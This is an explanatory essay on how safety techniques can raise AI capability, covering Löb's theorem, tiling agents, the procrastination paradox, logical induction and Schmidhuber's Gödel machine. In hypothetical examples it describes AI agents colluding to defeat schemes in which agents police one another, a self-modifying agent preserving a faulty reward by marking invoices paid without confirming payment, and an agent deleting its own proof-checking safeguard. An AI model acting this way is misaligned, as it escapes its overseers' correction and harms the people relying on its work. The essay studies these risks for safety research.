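# When AI safety techniques improve capability: self-trusting reasoning, complete decision procedures and formal proof

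## What does it mean for a safety technique to raise capability?

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests or building monitors that flag odd behaviour. Some of this work also makes the system better at its tasks. Developers have an easy reason to adopt a safety method that also improves their product, but a more capable system can do more damage if something else about it is wrong.

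A safety technique is a method whose stated purpose is to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. For example, a company might use an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to pay its invoices. Training the agent to ask a person before it sends money to an unfamiliar account is a safety technique. A method can meet this definition whether or not it works, and whatever other effects it has.

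Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many tasks, whatever the goals are. An invoice agent that gets better at reading contracts has gained capability, which would help it whether its goal was to pay the right amounts or to embezzle undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes technical safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which allows for research that does both.

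The meaning of "alignment" is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. On that definition, the invoice agent could have either capability or alignment without the other. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a weaker sense that people also use, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. In that sense, a more aligned agent is more useful by definition, so nobody needs an experiment to show that alignment work raises usefulness. Much disagreement comes from switching between the two senses. Below, "alignment" has the first sense.

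Dual-use knowledge or tools can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Software that finds security flaws is the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers find unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. It also warns that such tools may help attackers find flaws to exploit. Alignment methods can be dual-use too, because a system that follows instructions faithfully will follow bad ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment work may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives a similar warning about deliberate misuse. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. The second cites reported suicides that it attributes to missing or faulty alignment,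 and notes that the stakes rise as systems act with less oversight.

A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which illustrates it with three hypothetical models. Model B scores better than model A on some measure of safety and is otherwise no more capable. Model C also scores better than A on safety, but it is more intelligent in general. C's extra intelligence is the externality, and it makes it hard to judge whether C is safer than A, because greater intelligence can help a system avoid accidents and can also help it do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example of a safety goal with this problem. Training a model to be more truthful can make it more accurate, which is a capability gain. It can also make the model better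 calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest, and those gains belong more clearly to safety.

Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capability, which changes the gap between them rather than just raising both. Anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data, illustrates the difference. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much, and only those methods change the gap. Timing also matters, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do AI research, raises the question of whether offensive capabilities will arrive before the defences needed to counter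 them.

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion forum for AI safety and related subjects, includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the invoice agent stops forty times a day for approval, the tax is the delay. According to the LessWrong entry, a developer who faces no tax might as well align the system. EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises two responses distinguished by the researcher Paul Christiano, which are to get developers to accept the tax or to do the technical work that reduces it. The tax is negative when the safe method also performs better, for example because an agent that learns when to ask also makes fewer mistakes. The same improvement can also be a capabilities externality, so it may please someone who wants developers to adopt the method but worry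 someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast.

### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

In AI, safety gains are easy to confuse with capability gains, because getting a system to do what its user wants is part of what makes it useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that the two are easier to tell apart in ordinary computing, where few people would assume that a faster computer is more secure. The paper's title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

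Training chatbots on human preferences is probably the clearest case. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what people preferred. This can be described as teaching the model human values, but it also tends to raise capability because people prefer smarter answers. If the comparisons cover summaries, factual questions and computer code, training on them pushes the model towards being better at all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers who want to avoid this side effect should model things like friendship or moral norms, and leave task preferences to others.

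Work that raises capability can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, improves both accuracy and several measures of robustness and monitoring. Planning over longer periods is a less clear-cut example, because it lets a system reach harder goals but may also make it more prudent about steps it can't undo.

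The market also links safety to capability, because companies can't make much use of a system they can't control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes from this that alignment difficulties may hold back capability, since unsafe systems are poor tools for automated research. Casper and colleagues argue that worries about reliability and security are among the main things holding back adoption of AI agents, so progress on them enables innovation as well as protecting people. Removing that delay is a gain if it was only keeping useful products from people, but if it was giving researchers time to find deeper problems, they lose that time, and no measure of reliability will show the loss.

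Some people reply that the distinction is clear in principle. Capability is what a system can do, and "aimability" is how readily people can direct it at a chosen goal. Ren and colleagues record this argument but are not persuaded, because they found that common tests of alignment with human preferences mostly track general capability. That result counts against those tests more than against the distinction, since a test can fail to measure a property that exists. Some safety work is also well separated from capability. Certain risk evaluations and risk-management standards give a developer little competitive edge, so rivals can work on them together. Casper and colleagues compare such work to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft.

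### The central claim

Most safety techniques that raise capability do so by a limited amount and for a limited range of tasks. The strongest worry is about a more general technique, a reasoning method that has no gaps and is applied to itself. Researchers could pursue such a method for safety and still make a system more dangerous.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that systems smarter than humans may meet situations their programmers never experienced or imagined. A rule that works only in the situations somebody foresaw is therefore not safe enough. They also show that a decision rule can have gaps even in simple situations. If the decision-maker is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, there is exactly one action it will take. To choose well, it has to compare that action with the others, but given its code it will never take the others,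 so it is unclear what "what would happen if I did" refers to. They find that the two standard formulations of decision theory can't describe an ideal procedure for an AI system to approximate.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code. A system may therefore have to make a choice knowing that an exact copy of it faces the same one. Researchers still disagree about which decision procedure is correct in such cases.

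Self-applied reasoning is reasoning that a system uses to judge its own reasoning, changes to itself or its successors. A system that can rewrite its own code needs a way to judge the new version before switching to it. If its method can't assess some changes, it must either refuse changes that would have been fine or accept changes without good grounds. A safety researcher would therefore want the system to be able to establish that the new version will keep the old version's goals.

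But the same ability would let the system establish that the new version is better at reaching those goals, and the method doesn't depend on the goals being good. Soares and Fallenstein note that the problems of decision theory arise regardless of how one encodes an agent's preferences. A solution would presumably also work regardless of those preferences, so it would help a system keep its goals through many rounds of rewriting whether they were decent or slightly wrong. Nobody has yet produced such a method, so the case for the claim rests partly on logic and partly on analogy with existing techniques.

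### Four routes to harm

A safety technique that raises capability could do harm in at least four ways, and they don't stand or fall together.

If developers have failed to correct a system's bad goals, better reasoning makes the system more effective at pursuing them. It also makes the system more effective at helping a user pursue bad goals.

The system may lose weaknesses that people could have relied on. Several alignment proposals have AI agents police one another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes the hope behind these proposals, which is that each agent will betray the others and that this will keep them all honest. Agents that reason better about their own copies might collude instead.

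A safety technique that raises capability may spread and shorten the time left for safety work. Once other developers learn of it, they can build on it, whatever its inventors intended. In its discussion of competition between developers, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development gives researchers less time with systems at each level of capability, so they can expect to make less safety progress before the next level arrives.

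The technique may also make a developer willing to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That may well be the right decision if the safeguards work, but if they work less well than the developer believes, the technique has helped put a dangerous system into use.

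Different precautions block different routes to harm. Keeping a technique secret would slow its spread, but it would not protect against a system with bad goals inside the company that invented it. A technique could also make every individual system safer and still do harm on balance, by leading to more powerful systems sooner.

### What "complete" means

The phrase "a reasoning method with no gaps" can be confusing because "complete" has different technical meanings in logic, preference theory and agent design.

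In logic, a formal theory is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A complete theory with true axioms proves every truth that its language can express. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory can be complete if it includes enough arithmetic and a machine can check whether any given statement is one of its axioms. This result does not rule out a gap-free reasoner.

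An agent has complete preferences if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people seem to have incomplete preferences. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still be unable to after the medical salary rises by a hundred pounds a year. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer medicine.

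A complete decision procedure is a rule for choosing that gives an answer in every case, including cases that involve the agent's own reasoning or copies of it. The central claim uses "complete" in this sense, which doesn't require complete logic or complete preferences. An agent that can't prove or refute a statement can still act by assigning it a probability or using a cautious default. An agent that can't rank two options can still have a rule for picking one.

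Completeness in this sense is easy to achieve on its own, because a program that always does nothing has an answer for every case. A procedure would matter for safety, and for danger, if its answers were also good by the standard of the agent's goals. Cases in which the agent must assess its own reasoning are especially hard to cover. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, is an obstacle to the obvious approach, in which a system assumes that whatever it can prove is true.

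## Why can a reasoning system not simply trust its own proofs?

Small risks add up when a system changes itself many times. Suppose an AI system rewrites part of its code a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals. The probability that its goals remain intact throughout is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Better testing lowers the risk of each rewrite but doesn't eliminate it, and a system that keeps improving itself may go through far more than a thousand versions.

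In his post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, gave this as a reason to study mathematical proof. The post introduced a draft paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff. A proof is as reliable as the axioms it starts from. If the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first, and each rewrite adds no new risk. Yudkowsky had in mind proofs about changes to code, which runs on a chip that behaves very predictably, rather than proofs about the whole outside world. He was thinking especially of changes to the parts that represent the system's goals, where one mistake could be catastrophic.

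Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building successors much like itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward attempt at such an agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself, which ought to be the easiest successor to approve.

### An agent that acts only on proof

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. A sentence is provable if it can be derived from the axioms in a finite series of steps, each of which a computer can check. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, because a consistent system can still prove something false. Two standard systems are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers, and ZFC, a theory of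 sets strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. The invoice agent's goal might be that no money ever goes to an account the company hasn't approved. Before each payment, it would look for a proof that the payment respects this goal, and it wouldn't pay if it found none.

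*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more flexible version. One component, the suggester, may be very intelligent, but nobody has to trust it. It proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes) is at least as high as that of a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A second component checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. This design doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve much, but it should never do worse than the fallback, as long as whatever the system proves is true.

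In both versions, the agent has to justify rewriting its own code as it would any other action. It can't predict everything a better successor will do. If a person could predict every move of a chess program, she could play as well as the program. The agent has to rely instead on general facts about its successor, such as that it acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Reasoning of this kind, "Vingean reflection", became one of the research areas in MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

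### Löb's theorem

The agent's designers presumably trust its formal system, since they chose it. Löb's theorem limits how far the agent can share that trust.

Call the system T, and write □P for "P is provable in T". A system with enough arithmetic can express □P in its own language, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and numbers can encode such strings. The arrow below means "if ... then". Löb's theorem is:

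**If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.**

Anyone who thinks that T is sound will accept □P → P for every sentence P, even a false one. Similarly, one can accept that if a perfectly reliable witness reported a murder, there was a murder, without believing that there was one. But T itself can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives the full derivation, which in outline runs as follows:

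1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Let L be a sentence equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's techniques for self-reference guarantee that T's language contains such a sentence.
3. Suppose T proved L. It would then also prove □L, because it can verify any proof it has. From L and □L together it would derive P.
4. T can carry out the reasoning of step 3 itself, so T proves □L → □P.
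5. Steps 1 and 4 together give a proof in T of □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
7. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. With step 5, that gives a proof of P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If T proved this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

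A real machine can search only through proofs of limited length, but this limit does not let it escape the theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version that applies to such proofs. Roughly, if T can verify that, for every large k, a certain claim is true if it has a proof no longer than k, then T has such a proof once k is large enough.

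Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will cooperate. When this program meets a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T can also prove that both cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have now checked cooperation of this kind by machine.

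### Why the agent rejects its own copy

Suppose agent A reasons in T and is considering replacing itself with agent B. B also reasons in T, has the same goal and acts only on proofs. To approve the change, A has to prove that B's actions will achieve the goal.

1. By reading B's code, A can prove that B takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal.
2. So A can prove that, for any action B takes, "this action achieves the goal" is provable in T.
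3. To conclude that the action really does achieve the goal, A needs □P → P, where P is "this action achieves the goal".
4. A doesn't know which actions B will take, and B hasn't yet found its proofs, so A can't check them one at a time. It needs □P → P for every action that B might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P for a given action only if it already proves that the action achieves the goal. To cover every possible action, T would have to prove that all of them achieve the goal, including a payment of the company's entire balance to a thief.

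If T is sound, it cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. A therefore has no grounds for approving B, even though B is as careful as A, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Building self-trust into the axioms does not solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one can write down an extension of ZFC that includes the assumption that whatever it proves is true. This system is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including that the successor's fallback is the worst available policy. An agent using it could justify any action.

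The obstacle gives A no evidence against B. The designers, who aren't limited to reasoning within T, may have excellent reasons to think T is sound, and they can use that belief when they decide to build A. A can't use it because it isn't a theorem of T.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a smaller example of the same problem. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence that would permit some action. Although the machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does, it can't act on the report until it has obtained the proof and checked every line. The machine can also face this problem without an assistant, because there may be a short proof that a sentence is provable while the proof of the sentence itself is astronomically long.

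The designers can fix these two cases by letting the machine act on "P is provable" wherever it could have acted on P. But Weaver shows that this isn't enough in general. The machine might prove "either P is true or P is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then neither rule would permit the action, even though it clearly should be allowed. Delegation is harder still, because the machine has to approve in advance every judgement that another agent might make.

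### A chain of weaker successors

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Start with ZFC and call it T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption, for every sentence P, that if T0 proves P, then P is true. Let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can prove that whatever T6 proves is true, so by the argument of the last section it can approve a successor that uses T6. That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent is using T0, and the argument can't justify an eighth.

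Starting higher in the series only delays the end, since an agent with T1,000,000 still has only a million rewrites. Mathematicians can extend the series past all the finite numbers to a system that contains every Tn, but the first successor of an agent with that system would have to use some particular Tn, which again leaves a finite number of rewrites. The same holds however far the series is extended, because every descending sequence of the infinite numbers that label the systems comes to an end.

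Each successor also loses some mathematical power. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, such as 5 or 500, but not for all heights at once. The system one step above Peano arithmetic can prove it for all heights, so an agent that moved from that system down to Peano arithmetic would lose the theorem. An agent that kept rewriting itself down this chain might become faster, but it would lose more theorems along the way, even though the rewrites were meant to improve it.

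### Putting off the button for ever

Too much self-trust is also dangerous, so the designers cannot simply find some other way to give the agent more of it. Fallenstein and Soares use a story about a button to show this danger.

Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later, with the same code. If the agent trusts its own future reasoning completely, it can argue that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed. So it waits, and a moment later it makes the same argument again. The button never gets pressed, although at every moment the agent has what seems to be a proof that it will be.

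This is the procrastination paradox. Each version of the agent relies on the next, and no version ever does anything to justify that reliance. A deadline would block the argument, since the agent couldn't pass the job on at the last moment.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that its successor's reasoning is correct, and so has no argument for waiting. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that a good solution to one problem must not bring back the other. An agent therefore needs enough self-trust to allow harmless rewrites, but not so much that it can justify endless delay.

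People also disagree about whether work on the paradox matters for real AI systems, which don't act on formal proofs. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, and that work on one of them was very unlikely to be relevant. He compared the paper to a study of how to stop China's economy from shrinking, since an economy also improves itself. Yudkowsky's post draws an analogy with chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building a chess computer, but someone who doesn't know even that is confused about the game. He acknowledged that he couldn't be sure the analogy held.

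The button story gives a better reply than the analogy, because the agent's reasoning in it doesn't mention formal proofs and needs only enough trust in a successor. Fallenstein had also found almost the same paradox in a system that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed to reason with probabilities. This suggests that the problem extends beyond proof, though both examples involve idealised reasoners. Developers who approve a new model because it did well in tests don't need □P → P, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them. But they lack the near-certainty, over thousands of rewrites, that made proof attractive.

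### Ways around the obstacle within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents, each able to justify the next, whose power never falls below a fixed level. In one of them, each agent can rely on the next only if a number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The agent can check this for any particular n but can't prove it for all n at once, which prevents it from turning its trust in the next agent into trust in itself. However, the agent also proves that some n does encode such a contradiction, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which mathematicians have no reason to believe.

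Fallenstein and Soares describe a more natural result, which Fallenstein had proved earlier. There is an infinite series of sound systems in which each can prove that the next is right about statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each t. An example is "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". Because the series is infinite, an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. But the trust covers only statements of this form. "The button gets pressed at some time" isn't one of them, so the argument for procrastination fails, but the agent also can't use this trust to delegate goals of that kind. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to some agents that maximise utility over time, provided that later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate the quantities involved.

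Weaver changes what the agent has to establish before it acts. He adds the term "assertible" to the system's language for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow the step from P to "P is assertible" but omit the reverse step, because accepting it would mean trusting every justification at once, including those that rely on the step itself. With these axioms, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible.

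The designers then add a rule that if P would permit an action, "P is assertible" permits it too. The machine can now act on its assistant's reports, and on "either P is true or P is provable". But it loses part of ordinary logic, because it can't assume that every sentence either is or isn't assertible. It also never derives P itself. The rule lets it act without doing so, but only because the designers trust the system. The logic can't justify that trust, and the rule does nothing to correct it if it is misplaced.

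A successor that acts for itself needs more than this. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to forbid it to act and use it only to prove theorems. For a successor that does act, he requires the first agent to show that the goal is assertible to some number of levels (assertible, assertibly assertible and so on), and each later agent to show it to one level fewer than the agent before. The series of agents never ends, and a whole number can't go down forever, so the starting number can't be any particular whole number. The system is still consistent, because a single proof can mention only finitely many of the steps. Weaver calls both this solution and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's nonstandard, and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as they pose it.

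Ahrenbach studies the problem in the formal logics that philosophers have long used to describe knowledge and belief. Löb's proof works for belief as well as for provability if the agent can think about self-referential sentences and meets three conditions: it believes the consequences of its beliefs, it believes whatever the logic establishes, and when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that several of the most widely used logics meet all three conditions. Some of them also contain the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which seems to be part of the meaning of "know". In those logics, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones.

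Ahrenbach presents two "Löb-safe" logics with relaxed axioms. Any such logic must drop or weaken a principle that seemed obvious. Löb's proof no longer works if the agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, but a logic of knowledge needs a further restriction because of the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew this sentence, the sentence would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know the sentence, which makes it true. But this argument proves the sentence within the logic, so the agent does know it. Avoiding this contradiction requires restricting the axiom that whatever is known is true, the rule that the agent knows whatever is provable in the logic, or the use of self-reference.

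### Replacing proof with probability

An agent might not need certainty to trust itself. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). That removes one barrier, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent that reasons this way would have good reason to trust itself.

The best-developed theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016. It deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out, such as a very distant digit of pi. The theory can be pictured as a market in mathematical sentences. A contract on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its current price serves as the sentence's current probability. If the contracts on "this digit is even" and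 "this digit is odd" both cost 70 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.40 and pay out only $1. Reasonable prices shouldn't allow guaranteed profits like that for long.

Nobody can compute beliefs that allow no sure profits at all, because such beliefs would already include every mathematical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a weaker standard, calling a market a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit it, which means making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if a computer can carry it out in a time that grows only moderately as the days go by. They gave an algorithm that meets this standard, though it is far too slow for practical use.

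A logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability that it gives to sentence φ on day n, and let m be a later day. The result is roughly that

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is above p) is at least about p,

and the approximation improves as n grows. So if today's inductor learned that it would later be 90% confident in some sentence, it would now be about 90% confident too. It doesn't need to know what will change its mind. The reason is again the traders. If the inductor regularly discounted its own later judgement when that judgement was sound, a trader could make money by betting on the later price.

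This is much closer to ordinary trust than anything proof-based agents can manage, but the guarantee holds only in the long run. The inductor may make any finite number of mistakes, and Demski and colleagues warn that its early beliefs can be almost anything. That is a real weakness for an agent that may be unable to recover from its first serious error. A tiling agent also needs to trust later decisions, which trust in later beliefs does not yet provide. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by Demski, mentions a limited tiling result in this setting, but MIRI has not published it.

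Heuristic estimators, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2022, are another attempt to do without proof. Such an estimator would give a best guess of a mathematical quantity based on a set of arguments, and revise it when given more. It would treat things as independent until an argument showed a connection. One proposed requirement is that the estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any it could predict. This is a form of self-trust that doesn't involve proving one's own soundness. However, an estimate is not a guarantee, and a new argument might overturn it. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues still treated a fully satisfactory estimator as hypothetical.

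Researchers who study self-improvement in today's language models tend to accept approximate trust from the start. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies related limits for systems that must verify each change before they adopt it. Rice's theorem is less restrictive than the Löbian obstacle, because a cautious agent can reject the changes it can't decide about and still accept many others, whereas the Löbian obstacle rules out even a change that alters nothing.

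### Results on trust since 2025

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other agent when given the chance. The second agent may be a later version of the first.

Demski and colleagues work with updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present evidence. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, covering every situation it might face. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any policy that includes self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some policy without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation has settled everything in advance, so there is no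 later reasoning for the agent to trust.

In the other version the agent chooses each action separately, uncertain about how it will choose elsewhere. That is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its choices, which gives it a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose someone offers it a green button and a red one, wipes its memory of the choice and offers them again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red now, and so may get $5 instead of $10.

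The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise. It shows that no self-modification has higher expected utility than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. This satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent needs to know only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. A self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications, which excludes nearly everything that worries people about self-improving AI. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Even under these assumptions, the agent merely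 has no strict preference for changing itself, so an agent that is indifferent between keeping and removing a safeguard could still remove it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript with no sign of review, claims to weaken the assumption about future choices. It first shows, in a step that is easy to check, that any error in the agent's estimate makes the conclusion wrong by at most the same amount. It then argues, under further conditions, that the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. If that is right, the theorem would apply to more realistic agents, but an average is a weak guarantee for safety. The average error can shrink to zero even if the agent, on rare occasions, makes a terrible rewrite, and one such rewrite could be enough to lose the original goals.

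Demski also has a project on trust between people and AI, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers. The project uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing the progress of AI, to study when one should trust the other.

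## Would a system that could trust itself be safer, or only stronger?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber wanted a better problem solver, not a safer one, but his rule for accepting rewrites is close to what a safety researcher would ask for. This makes the design a good example for examining the difference between safety and strength.

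### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, which deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, a formula that says how good each possible future is. In Schmidhuber's standard example, the utility at time t is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life at time T:

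u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)]

The proof searcher produces candidate programs, each of which Schmidhuber calls a "switchprog", along with proofs about them. It can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has read from the machine's own memory, so it can't write down an invalid step. A candidate gets to run only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation, this is:

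**u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t)**

Once the searcher has such a proof, a built-in routine checks that time t hasn't already passed and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware. It can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher and even the axioms.

The right-hand side of the theorem includes the value of continuing to search, since a machine that keeps its present code may find a better rewrite later. Suppose a candidate would help a little now but make a much larger improvement harder to find. Keeping the present code could then be worth more, and the target theorem for that candidate would be false. This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. For any formally stated utility function, and assuming the axioms are consistent, switching to a candidate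 that passes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof also accounts for any further rewrites the new code will make, so the machine doesn't need a second system to supervise the first.

The theorem compares the candidate with what this searcher, using these axioms, might find later, not with every program that could exist, so "global" is a strong word for the result. The axioms can also be consistent but false. If they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the machine can validly prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

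The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove. Programmers often improve software on evidence that falls well short of proof, so Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much either if no proof exists is too quick. It also isn't clear that the machine would ever rewrite itself. In a simple environment where it can get the maximum reward by pressing a lever for ever, a short proof will show that it should start pressing. In a richer environment, the best strategy may be impossible to compute, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best, so the search might never end. A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher also runs into the Löbian obstacle, because the machine has to rely on proofs that its successor hasn't found yet.

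### The same proof protects any goal

The proof requirement looks like an excellent safety device. Schmidhuber argues that the machine couldn't swap its utility function for a bogus one with enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the swap was useful according to its existing function. A machine under this rule won't drift from its original goal, provided that its axioms are true.

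But the proof requirement is also how the machine improves. A rewrite passes because it raises expected utility, so designers can't keep the protection without the gain in strength. The utility function is only a placeholder in the target theorem, and the optimality proof assumes nothing about it except that it can be written formally.

Suppose the designers of the invoice agent want it to pay suppliers, but reward it each time it marks an invoice as paid. If the agent is a Gödel machine, it will accept a rewrite that marks invoices faster. It will reject one that makes it confirm that the money arrived, because confirming takes time and earns no reward. It will also reject a rewrite that replaces the faulty reward with the one the designers meant, so its rule for accepting rewrites preserves a faulty goal just as it would preserve the right one.

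Some improvements are also much easier to prove worthwhile than others. Schmidhuber points out that it may be simple to prove this for doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, whatever the precise utilities are. That rewrite would help a machine with almost any goal. He also imagines a machine with a hundred years to live that spends ten of them building itself faster hardware from materials in its environment. A proof that a rewrite is good for people would need axioms about people, and nobody knows how to write those. So the first rewrites a machine proved worthwhile would probably be general gains in capability.

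The proof requirement doesn't even prevent the machine from removing that requirement. Schmidhuber notes that in some dull environments the machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because by its own utility function it loses nothing of value.

### When self-modification is harmless

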